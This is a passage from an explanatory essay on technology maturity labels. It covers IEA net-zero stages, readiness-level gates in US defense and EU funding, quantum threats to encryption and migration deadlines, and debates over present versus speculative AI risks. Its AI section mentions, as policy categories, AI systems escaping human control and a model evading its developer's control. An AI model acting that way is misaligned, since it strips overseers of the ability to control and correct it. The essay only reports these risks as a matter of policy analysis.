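Numbered levels and curves with named stages make the next step look due. Kerry's sentence is a small example, because it turned a requirement into a prediction. Birol had said that half the cuts "will need to come from" immature technologies, and Kerry said that they "are going to come from" those technologies.

The difference is large because the IEA built its scenario by assuming that the world reaches net zero in 2050 and then calculating what must happen first. The 46% is the share that immature technologies must supply on that pathway, not an estimate of how likely they are to supply it.

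IEA's *The need for net zero demonstration projects* (2022) sets out the timetable that the scenario required.

| Stage in 2022 | Example | On the market in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Carbon capture at cement plants | By 2024 |
| Large prototype | Steel made with hydrogen | By 2026 |
| Small prototype | Cooling without refrigerants | By 2030 for most |

To meet these dates, companies would have to go from first prototype to market about 20% faster, on average, than the fastest energy technologies had before. A reader who treats the table as a schedule therefore expects an unprecedented pace.

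The large engineering projects have progressed more slowly since then. The IEA's *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding*, a 2026 summary, reports that almost 90% of announced carbon capture projects have not reached a final investment decision. Companies have made that decision for only 5% of the near-zero-emissions steel capacity announced since 2020. Some of these projects are recent and may still go ahead, but an announcement does not mean that a plant will be built.

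The same summary handles early-stage technologies more carefully. It describes fusion and solid-state cooling as at early stages of readiness and adds that they are unlikely to reach significant market shares within a decade, so a reader can no longer assume that the next stage is coming soon. But "unlikely" is still vague. It means a chance of at most 33% in the IPCC's vocabulary and 20% to 45% in that of US intelligence agencies, and the IEA's summary specifies neither range.

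There is little evidence that readers make this error. The IEA's figures and the technologies that never leave the hype cycle's trough show that the belief would often be wrong, but not how many people hold it. An experiment could present the same technology as "level 6" and as "level 6 of 9". If the second version led people to expect an earlier arrival, the visible remaining steps would be the likely reason.

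### Treating everything under one label as alike

The label "demonstration or prototype" covers very different things. The IEA's note on demonstration projects describes them as among the first units built at full commercial size, and in some sectors one can cost more than $1 billion. A small prototype may be a device on a laboratory bench. In the IEA's scenario, technologies at these two stages reach the market about six years apart, yet the phrase "technologies that we don't yet have" groups both with things that nobody has thought of.

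Labels can distort even simple estimates. Tajfel and Wilkes (1963), in *Classification and Quantitative Judgement*, asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines. For some participants, the four shorter lines always carried the letter A and the four longer ones the letter B. These participants exaggerated the difference between the longest A and the shortest B, although the lines increased in length by even steps. There was weaker evidence that they also saw lines with the same letter as more alike.

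If the same holds for tiers, readers would overestimate the gap between the most advanced "speculative" technology and the least advanced "emerging" one. In the experiments on risk matrices, people similarly favored actions that would move a risk into a differently colored cell. Judging lines or colored grids is different from reading a technology report, however. People in the line experiment could also see what they were judging, while a legislator reading a list of 50 technologies has little besides the label to go on. The effect may therefore be stronger for maturity labels, but this is a guess.

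### When readers get numbers instead

The obvious alternative to a misleading label is a probability. A common objection is that numbers make officials too bold, because a figure like 70% looks scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this objection in survey experiments where national security professionals responded to assessments expressed in numbers or in words.

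Numerical probabilities made professionals less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. A possible explanation is that "likely" lets readers imagine whatever odds suit the action they already favor, as Kennedy may have done with "a fair chance", while a stated 65% reminds them of the 35% chance of failure. The result contradicts the usual objection to numerical probabilities, though the decisions were hypothetical.

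Numbers had the opposite effect when the professionals assessed probabilities themselves, increasing their overconfidence, especially among those who were worst at the task. So a number helps a reader when it comes from a good forecaster but can do harm when an untrained person has to invent it.

*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that such overconfidence is common in a study of 1,894 national security officials. According to ScienceBlog's *Military Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*, they came from more than 40 NATO and partner countries and made over 60,000 assessments. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time.

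Overconfidence like this worsens a forecaster's Brier score, on which lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If only 60% of such forecasts are right, the average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 an official would get by answering 50% to everything. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance, so at least part of the problem seems quick to fix.

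A reader who is given only the label "emerging" has to estimate when the technology will arrive, and the officials were overconfident in their own estimates. A publisher who leaves out the probability to avoid false precision may be leaving the estimate to someone who will make a worse one. The officials were judging security questions, however, and may be more or less confident about technology.

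### An experiment on maturity labels

None of these experiments gave people a readiness level, a hype cycle stage or the words "emerging" and "speculative". The "breakthrough" trial comes closest, because the term describes the state of the evidence for a drug. That trial provides evidence only for the first error, reading a status as a probability of success. The evidence for the other two errors comes from particular cases or from other kinds of labels.

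A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take finished development programs, remove their names, and write up the test results that each one had at an early date. One group of program managers would read only "readiness level 6". A second would read a plain description of the test, a third would read both, and a fourth would read the level with a forecast from someone with a good forecasting record. Each manager would estimate the chance that the system entered service within ten years and decide whether to fund it.

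With about 120 people per version, the researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the drop from 31% to 16% in the "breakthrough" trial. The programs have already ended, so the researchers could also check which version led to more accurate estimates.

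## Readiness levels as conditions for funding and procurement

A program manager can weigh a project's readiness level against everything else known about the project. Requiring a set level for funding or approval removes much of that freedom. It also gives the people who assign the level a stake in the result.

### How the Pentagon's scale became a rule

Readiness levels became a condition for US weapon programs within about ten years. In 1999 GAO compared military and commercial products and recommended wider use of the scale, and the Pentagon endorsed it in 2001, according to the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). In January 2006 Congress required a senior official to certify each major program before full development could start. In 2009 it also required the official's finding on technology to be based on an independent review, according to the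 notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*.

The statute refers to technology "demonstrated in a relevant environment", which is close to the definition of level 6, but it contains no readiness number. The numbers come from the Pentagon, which, according to Olechowski and colleagues, matches its three main approvals to levels 4, 6 and 7.

| Approval | What it starts | Expected level | Related legal requirement in 2026 |
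|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | Work to mature the technology and reduce risk | 4 | The official considers whether there is a plan to reduce known risks |
| Milestone B | Engineering and manufacturing development | 6 | The official considers whether the technology has worked in a relevant environment |
| Milestone C | Production | 7 | An independent technical risk assessment before production |

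Milestone B matters most because it usually marks the formal start of a program and the first very large commitment of money. GAO advises that a technology reach "at least a TRL 6 and preferably a TRL 7" before product development starts.

The Pentagon's guidebook illustrates the difference between levels 6 and 7 with a small helmet-mounted display. It puts the display at level 6 because vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots have tried early versions. To reach level 7 as infantry equipment, the display would need a trial with soldiers who carry it long distances on foot, in harsh weather and possibly in combat.

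Cost growth in programs that started below level 7 supports GAO's advice. The main argument against it is that someone has to pay for a nearly full-scale prototype before the program that needs it is approved. The advice is often impractical for ships and spacecraft, which cost so much per unit that the Pentagon may test the first one and then put it into service instead of building a separate prototype.

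### Who rates and who decides

The 2023 guidebook sets out the process:

1. The program manager consults the Pentagon's research and engineering office, chooses a team of outside experts, and gives them a list of possible critical technologies with the test evidence.
2. The experts suggest changes to the list and judge whether each technology has worked in a relevant environment. If one hasn't, they judge whether the manager's plan for reducing the risk is good enough.
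3. The program manager prepares the report, which includes the experts' findings, and may attach a memo that disagrees with them.
4. The acquisition chief of the military service reviews the report and sends it to the research and engineering office, which gives its own assessment to the official responsible for the milestone.
5. That official approves the program, postpones the decision, or considers whether looser requirements would bring the risk down.

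The program manager therefore helps to choose the assessors and prepares the report the program depends on. Several things limit this conflict of interest. The experts must be independent of the program and may have to declare that they have no conflicts, and the research and engineering office can disagree with everyone below it. Programs that undergo a separate independent technical risk assessment don't have to write the report, though they still have to assess their technologies. The guidebook warns that the levels should not replace professional judgment.

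Until late 2024, the official could also waive the requirement in order to meet critical national security objectives. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Deskbook* (2009) said officials would grant waivers "only in extraordinary circumstances", but this does not show how many they granted. The official could not delegate the decision, and budget documents had to flag a program with a waiver until it met the requirements.

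### What changed in 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 Congress replaced the certification with a list of 15 factors that the official must confirm having considered before approving Milestone B. One factor is that the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment. Read literally, the law lets the official consider the lack of a demonstration and approve the program anyway. The same act removed the waiver, which was no longer needed, along with the budget flag and the ban on delegation.

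The official must still keep a written record of the decision and send it to Congress within 15 days, and committees can ask for an explanation. Independent assessments are still mandatory before Milestone B and before production, according to PolicyRisk's *Independent Technical Risk Assessments*, but Congress dropped the one before Milestone A. It also dropped a stricter rule for that stage. Under the older text, which Justia reproduces, a program could develop a new technology itself only if the official was highly confident that this would not delay fielding. Otherwise, the technology had to mature first.

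Counsel Stack's *Major defense acquisition programs* shows that the next defense act, in December 2025, changed the Milestone B list only by removing a factor about the council that reviews military requirements, which left 14 factors. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no change to the Pentagon's instruction for major programs since November 2021. MITRE's *TMaF Overview* (2025) still gives level 6 as the minimum for Milestone B. So the department still expects level 6, but the law no longer makes Milestone B a strict gate on maturity.

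Some programs skip the milestone by taking the "middle tier" route, which is for prototypes that the military can field within five years and for buying proven systems quickly. The guidebook suggests that these programs may not need a readiness assessment if their technology is proven, and that a shorter one is enough if part of it is new. Someone therefore has to judge whether a technology is proven before deciding whether to assess it, and that person may want the program to move quickly.

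The Pentagon has also begun to use alternative purchasing methods for nuclear and strategic systems, including a sea-launched cruise missile, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*. This may be sensible if delay is the greater danger, but it means the readiness gate covers fewer of the programs where failure would be expensive.

### Start and end levels in European research

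European funders often specify the readiness level at which a project should start and the level it should reach. An expert group advising the European Commission recommended the readiness scale in 2011, partly so that EU money would support pilot production as well as research. Horizon 2020, the EU's research program from 2014 to 2020, adopted the scale, and its successor, Horizon Europe, still uses it.

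The European Innovation Council, which is part of Horizon Europe, divides its funding by readiness level. Its 2025 Transition calls offered grants of up to €2.5 million to projects that had reached level 3 or 4 and aimed for level 5 or 6. Its Pathfinder scheme funds earlier research, and its Accelerator supports companies from about level 6.

Mihály Héder criticized this use of the scale in *From NASA to EU* (2017), arguing that the scale had gradually lost its concreteness and sophistication as it spread beyond space programs. The definitions of levels 5 and 6 support his argument. At NASA, level 5 concerns a component or breadboard and level 6 a model or prototype of a system, so an engineer can tell them apart by looking at the hardware. In the Horizon 2020 list, level 5 is "technology validated in relevant environment" and level 6 is "technology demonstrated in relevant environment".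 These definitions differ only in the words "validated" and "demonstrated", and an applicant could defend either word for the same test.

The change of setting matters as much as the wording. NASA's assessors knew which mission a part was for, so they could work out which conditions would stress it. A European funding call may attract medical software, farm machinery and new materials, and each applicant decides what environment is relevant.

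EARTO, an association of European research and technology organizations, made a case for the scale in *The TRL Scale as a Research & Innovation Policy Tool* (2014). It said the levels help researchers, companies and funders discuss where a project stands, and it described each level more fully. It also accepted that the scale deals poorly with setbacks and with the organizational side of innovation.

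This defense is reasonable for a conversation between a funder and a laboratory, but weaker for an eligibility rule, where a vague definition can decide who gets the money. Fuller descriptions of the levels would help in both cases, and Héder's criticism is largely an argument for writing them.

### Do ratings drift up to the required level?

When funding requires level 6, a team at level 5 has an incentive to claim level 6. GAO warns that contractors' managers may be too optimistic about maturity, especially before they win a contract, and that program managers may accept immature technology because they need its promised performance to secure funding. These warnings are the impressions of people with long experience, not measurements.

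The known cases are ambiguous. The US weather satellites and the Columbia-class submarine both looked more mature on paper than they were, but neither case shows that anyone adjusted a rating to pass a gate.

The risk is probably greater where applicants rate themselves. For its 2025 call for proposals, the Pentagon office OE-I set minimum entry and exit levels on a broader maturity scale and required each team to assess itself, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). Self-assessment takes few resources and makes a team think about what it still has to do, but the first rating comes from the team with the most to gain from it.

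To test whether ratings are inflated to pass Milestone B, a researcher could have an outside team rate the same technologies again. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the team lowered 20% of the level 6 ratings but only 5% of the level 4 and 5 ratings, which are too low to pass. Pressure to pass the milestone would then be the likely explanation. A large number of technologies arriving at the milestone rated exactly 6 would prove little, because an honest manager would also schedule the review for when the technology reached level 6.

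### Do projects change shape to fit?

Raytheon told GAO that it assesses its own research projects and aligns promising technologies with Pentagon efforts, because this can make the company more competitive. Such alignment may make the research more useful, but it also means the Pentagon's timetable influences which ideas get attention.

A call that sets both a start level and an end level also gives applicants a reason to underrate their technology, which a simple minimum does not. A team whose technology is already at level 5 may be tempted to call it level 4, because the progress it promises will look larger and easier to deliver. Such underrating is plausible, but there is even less evidence for it than for inflated ratings.

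Broad projects are also hard to label because applicants can present them at more than one readiness level. If a new medical scanner combines a detector at level 3 with software at level 7, the proposal can emphasize either part without making a false statement about any test.

### Is there too little money for the middle levels?

Research agencies usually pay for early work, while buyers want something close to finished, and costs rise steeply in between. If research money stops at level 4 and procurement money starts at level 6, a good technology can run out of funds before it qualifies for procurement. People call this gap the "valley of death".

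The term covers two problems. The first is paying for the step from a laboratory result to a realistic prototype, at roughly levels 4 to 6. The second is finding a buyer for a prototype that already works, and American complaints are often about this one. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, a commentary on the recent reforms, asserts that technology firms regularly demonstrate compelling prototypes that rarely reach the forces, but the passage gives no figures. The many energy technologies that the IEA describes as stalled at level 9 also face the second problem, which extra money for prototypes would not solve.

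It is unclear whether readiness-level gates cause the funding gap for unproven prototypes, since investors would be wary of such prototypes even without readiness levels. A scale can make the gap easier to see and fill. The European Innovation Council's Transition calls, for example, target almost exactly this range. The danger is that separate funders each set a sensible limit without checking whether their limits leave a gap.

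### What a gate is good for

The common vocabulary matters most when someone outside a program has to compare projects. In 2010 GAO found that the US Department of Energy could not clearly tell policymakers how far two key technologies for cutting carbon dioxide emissions from coal plants had progressed, because it had no standard benchmarks and did not assess maturity systematically. Legislators were debating climate policy at the time and could not easily judge how much more money the technologies would need.

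A gate also gives warning of an immature technology before a program signs its largest contracts. GAO suggests three responses: use a mature alternative, persuade the user to change the requirements, or keep developing the technology outside the program. All three are much cheaper before the design is fixed, but the warning helps only if someone acts on it.

A manager can also use a gate to refuse a component. GAO's experts thought that assessments can protect managers from pressure to accept immature technology. When a senior officer or a supplier objects, a manager who can point to a rule and a missing test is in a much stronger position than one who can only say they don't trust the sensor. This protection depends on the rule being strict, so the 2024 change in the law may have weakened it.

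### Alternatives in use

Funders can ask for the evidence behind a readiness level without relying on the number. In October 2018 the US Navy contracted two companies to build prototypes of a device that jams enemy radar and to demonstrate them in a relevant environment. In July 2019 an independent Navy team checked the companies' own assessments against the designs and other technical information. The Navy concluded that the technology was available and proposed a middle-tier program. Because there were two rival prototypes, the Navy could compare them as well as judge whether each was good enough. GAO presents the case as good practice, but its account ends before the jammer entered service, so it shows only that the demonstrations informed the decision.

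According to Defense Acquisition Magazine, OE-I had found by the end of 2022 that a technology could have high readiness levels and still lack a funded military requirement or be impractical for its intended users. The Transition Maturity Framework therefore rates requirements and readiness for users as well as technology readiness. OE-I added the framework to its selection process for the 2025 fiscal year, too recently to show whether more of its projects reach the forces.

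Prizes remove the need for a readiness rating, because the sponsor pays only for a result. In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert course of about 140 miles. The best entry covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 the prize was $2 million, and five vehicles finished a course of similar length. An assessor would have struggled to predict that from the 2004 results.

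A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee has proposed raising the potential value of the Pentagon's technology prizes. Larger prizes might attract more entrants, but losers still pay for their own prototypes, so teams without money may stay away. Winning also shows only that a vehicle can handle the organizers' course. The cars that finished in 2005 had not dealt with city traffic, so a buyer who wanted them for city driving would have needed another test.

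## Maturity and risk: when to act on an unproven technology

A funder who waits for proof before paying for a technology usually risks little more than a missed opportunity. People often take the same approach to dangerous technologies, in an argument with three steps:

1. The technology is immature.
2. Any harm from it is therefore distant or improbable.
3. Protection can therefore wait.

The conclusion is sometimes right, but every step can fail.

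### Where the argument can fail

A maturity label usually describes how close a technology is to serving customers, who want it to work reliably for years at a price they can afford, but someone who wants to use it for harm may need it to work only once. The label may also be out of date, or be based on published tests when the most advanced work is secret.

An immature technology can still arrive soon, since development times vary as widely as NASA's records show. A distant technology can also be quite likely to arrive eventually. Even a small chance of arrival can justify protection if the harm is large enough compared with the cost of preventing it. The decision also depends on lead time, the time it takes to put protection in place. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 3% chance of arriving in each of the next 30 years and a 10% chance of never arriving. Protection costs 100, takes eight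 years to build and prevents a harm of 1,000.

| Decision | Years without protection | Chance of arrival in those years | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 1 to 8 | 24% | 240 |
| Start in five years | 1 to 13 | 39% | 390 |

Waiting adds 150 to the expected harm, all of it from years 9 to 13. It can save at most 100, and only if the planner later decides not to build the protection. Protection begun today wouldn't be ready within five years, so even if nothing happens in that time, that is no reason to wait.

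A shorter lead time could change the answer. Waiting would be sensible if the protection took one year to build and the planner could count on two years' warning.

### Quantum computers and encryption

Most internet traffic depends on RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. RSA is secure because ordinary computers can't factor very large numbers in a reasonable time, and elliptic-curve encryption relies on a related problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a method that would solve both problems quickly on a large quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states called qubits.

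Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer large enough to break current encryption. Current devices have between hundreds and a few thousand qubits, according to Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. Teitsma, Ahmed and van Velzen (2025), in *Quantum Organisational Readiness Levels*, call the technology "not mature yet" and offer a nine-level scale for companies that want to use it, starting with awareness. A bank could reasonably stay at level 1 for years, but it may still need to replace its encryption now, because an attacker can copy its messages today and read them once a large enough machine exists.

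Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, discussed how soon organizations need to prepare. His test, known as Mosca's inequality, is that migration is already late if:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to migrate to new encryption, and z is the number of years until a capable machine exists.

If a hospital needs five years to migrate to new encryption and its records must stay secret for ten years, the last record it sends under the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15.

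| Machine arrives | Records at risk, if someone has copied them |
|---|---|
| Year 16 | None |
| Year 12 | Those sent between year 2 and year 5 |
| Year 8 | Those sent between two years ago and year 5 |

If the machine arrives in year 12, delaying the migration by a year puts another year of records at risk. If it arrives in year 8, some of the vulnerable records have already been sent, and migration can't protect them.

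The inequality assumes that someone has copied the data and will still want it years later, which is more plausible for diplomatic cables than for most shopping orders. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or wrote a program. An attacker can't forge one until the machine exists, so x doesn't apply and migration is late only if y is greater than z. But for equipment that nobody can update, migration takes as long as the equipment stays in service.

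### How long until a capable machine?

The value of z is a forecast, and people disagree about it. In Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, dated March 2026, 26 experts put the chance of a code-breaking machine at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15, depending on whether their answers are read low or high. The previous report, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, gave about 19–34% within 10 years. Some of the increase may come from the later end date, but most of it probably reflects faster progress than the experts had expected.

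The survey has no record of past forecasts to show whether these experts are well calibrated, and Mosca runs a quantum-security company that benefits from concern about the threat. On the other hand, the experts were asked about a machine that could break a 2,048-bit RSA key within 24 hours. An attacker with an archive of copied messages could wait months for a key to be broken, so the threat might begin earlier, with a slower machine.

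Estimates of the size of the machine have fallen quickly. The table gives sizes in physical qubits. Qubits make errors, so engineers have to combine many physical qubits into each reliable one.

| Published | Encryption broken | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Superconducting circuits | About 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Superconducting circuits | Under 1 million | Under a week |
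| March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Superconducting circuits | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| March 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The neutral-atom figures come from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), which also describes smaller machines that would take longer. The cat-qubit estimate comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026). Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a company developing cat qubits.

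The remaining gap is larger than the table suggests. The smallest estimate is only about ten times the qubit count of today's larger devices, but it assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a certain type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If that time were an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. The estimates for RSA on ordinary superconducting circuits are more comparable, and they fell about twentyfold in six years because of better methods. Since methods are improving as well as hardware, measuring only today's machines misses part of the progress.

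### Waiting for a warning

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, argue that organizations should not wait until someone breaks a small key before migrating. They expect progress to come in jumps as engineers solve each problem of scale. If a laboratory solved all these problems before it broke a 32-bit key, it might break a 256-bit key soon afterwards. A public demonstration on 32 bits could therefore mean that it was already too late to migrate.

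Developers may also stop publishing their best results. Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits behind their estimate and released a cryptographic proof that lets others check the main claim without seeing the circuits. They think the first sign of a capable machine could be theft on a blockchain, the public ledger of a cryptocurrency.

Their warning is about cryptocurrency, where lead times are especially long because many independent users have to agree on a change. Coins can't migrate if their owners have lost the private keys needed to move them. Babbush and colleagues estimate that as many as 2.3 million dormant bitcoin are vulnerable. For these, y has no upper limit, and only a change in the network's rules could stop a thief from taking them.

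A better argument for waiting is that the replacement encryption can be immature too. In 2022, researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate for the new standards. HAWK, a signature method, had reached the third round of a US selection process when its designers withdrew it in July 2026, after a published attack weakened it. An organization that had adopted either one early would have had to migrate a second time, and until it did, its data might have been less safe than before.

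This is a reason to choose carefully, but a weak reason to do nothing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August 2024, and common software such as OpenSSH and Java now supports it. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend that organizations use hybrid encryption during the transition, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Żarski and colleagues find that replacing the exchange of secret keys, which protects copied data, adds little overhead. Replacing signatures and upgrading devices with slow radio links are harder.

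### The deadlines moved in 2026

The US government originally aimed to move its systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2035, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. NIST's transition plan, which dates from November 2024, would discourage methods vulnerable to quantum computers after 2030 and ban them after 2035. Regenscheid (2026) repeated those dates in a March presentation, but the plan was still a draft in NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* list of publications this summer.

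On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed an order with earlier dates for the most important civilian systems. The order (Federal Register, 2026) calls for them to use new methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. It also starts the process of requiring certain contractors to comply by the end of 2030, and directs NIST to finish a trial migration on some of its own systems by the end of 2027. One of the order's stated reasons is the threat from copied data.

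Two days later the White House budget office told agencies to submit migration plans by October 22, according to the law-firm summary *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. The office also extended the 2030 date to systems holding highly sensitive data. In late October NIST published guidance on which systems to migrate first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). Australia and the EU are also working towards 2030, though with different priorities (Gayton, 2026, *Post-quantum regulations converge on 2030*).

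The expert survey gives a rough idea of what the earlier date achieves.

| Migration finished | Data must stay secret for | Last data must stay secret until | Chance of a capable machine by about then |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 5 years | End of 2035 | 28–49% |
| End of 2030 | 10 years | End of 2040 | 51–70% |
| End of 2035 | 5 years | End of 2040 | 51–70% |

Bringing the date forward by five years considerably lowers the risk for five-year secrets. But on these estimates, an agency that waits until the 2030 deadline to protect ten-year secrets is more likely than not to be too late for the last of them. The estimates could easily be wrong by a few years in either direction, but an agency can't know which, and it can usually migrate its longest-lived secrets first.

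### When "if" turns into "then"

The opposite mistake is to treat a possibility as a certainty. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized ethical writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement for doing this. An argument might begin with the remote possibility that brain implants will one day let people share thoughts, and end by demanding an ethical response now, as if the implants were certain to arrive. Nordmann thought this wasted limited ethical concern on imagined technologies when existing ones needed it.

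Arithmetic supports part of his complaint. A scenario that requires four independent developments, each with a 30% chance, has less than a 1% chance of happening, and readers can overlook this when the scenario is described vividly.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that the issue of speculation is a red herring, because ethicists should work on whatever matters most, whether present or future. She argued that avoiding speculative cases altogether would leave scientists without ethical guidance while their work was still taking shape, and would rule out some of the most important ethical projects.

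Roache can accept that concern is limited and that careless writers lose track of their "ifs". Roache and Nordmann disagree mainly about whether remoteness alone makes a subject a lower priority. Nordmann thinks present problems have a stronger claim on ethicists. Roache thinks this ranking doesn't follow until someone has compared what is at stake in each case, and the probability and cost calculations require the same comparison.

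Encryption is a useful test of both views. The US order begins by stating, with no "if", that the arrival of large quantum computers "will pose a significant threat", the kind of wording Nordmann objected to. But the policy doesn't depend on that certainty. A 28% chance that such computers arrive within ten years is enough to justify migration when the cost is modest compared with the harm, and the officials planning it know what to do and how long they have.

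Nordmann's objection is stronger when nobody can identify a useful step to take now. Debating the rules for thought-sharing implants in 2007 probably did little for people who might receive one decades later. But a short discussion might have shown whether any preparation would take a long time, so the objection is a better reason to limit the attention a remote technology gets than to ignore it entirely.

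### Present and future harms from AI

AI revived the argument about whether distant risks take attention from present ones. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June, an editorial in *Nature* called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks, and described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already worried that stories about superintelligence could distract from pressing issues.

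These critics ranked the risks by the state of the evidence, putting existing harms ahead of speculative ones. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, objects that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In one widely cited survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reached human level. That number is a rough opinion, but a 5% chance of an outcome that bad would be too high to ignore.

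Whether future risks deserve attention is a separate question from whether talking about them distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how such talk affects public concern, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

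Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be.

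The catastrophe headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If those headlines also distracted readers from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
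| Likely within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Serious if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the best evidence for distraction, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. A small distraction effect could still exist, but the evidence for one is weak.

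People also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones, and as about equally serious. The similar seriousness ratings may reflect the scale more than people's beliefs, because a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to separate widespread job losses from the end of humanity.

The experiments don't settle the wider dispute. Participants can worry more about everything at once, but Nordmann's argument was about competition for limited resources, such as a legislature's hearings or a foundation's money. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that people should generally presume such claims of distraction to be false, which is more than the study can support. Testing for competition would mean tracking grants, hearings or newspaper space over several years. Reading five headlines once also can't show what years of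 coverage might do.

Extinction messages may fail to distract people partly because they don't move people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on these messages have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organizations that run or study public campaigns, so they have practical experience but also an interest in which messages get funded.

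### Deciding on thin evidence

The second International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, describes the evidence for each risk, the gaps in that evidence and the difficulties for policymakers, but doesn't rank risks by how well established they are. It treats criminal use of AI-generated content as a present harm. It reports that experts disagree widely about loss of control, where AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, and that systems at the time were judged not capable enough to cause it. That judgment applies to particular models and needs to be rechecked regularly, like any maturity label.

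The report calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in useless or harmful rules, and if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. The first edition, in January 2025, described a partial solution in which new evidence of a risk triggers specific safeguards, as in some AI companies' own policies. This works only if the evidence appears early enough to put the safeguards in place before the harm occurs. That is plausible for a software filter that may take weeks, but much less so for training inspectors or securing a laboratory against a foreign intelligence service.

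Since 2025, governments have differed in how they handle the distinction between existing and speculative harms. In February of that year, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although bias is among the best-documented harms of AI. The stated reason was a focus on national security and crime, so this is weak evidence that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. It does show that a government can drop a harm from its agenda even if public concern about that harm stays the same.

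The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must assess loss of control as well as cyberattacks, although criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks and the case for loss of control depended mainly on laboratory tests and argument.

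California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. The law doesn't use the words "existing" or "speculative", and it can cover harms that have never happened. But it doesn't say how probable a harm must be to count as "foreseeable", so a company and a regulator who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether a risk qualifies.

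## Capability levels at AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have written their own rules for when a risk calls for action. These rules depend mostly on what a model can do rather than on how well proven it is, partly because readiness levels fit AI badly.

### Why readiness levels fit AI badly

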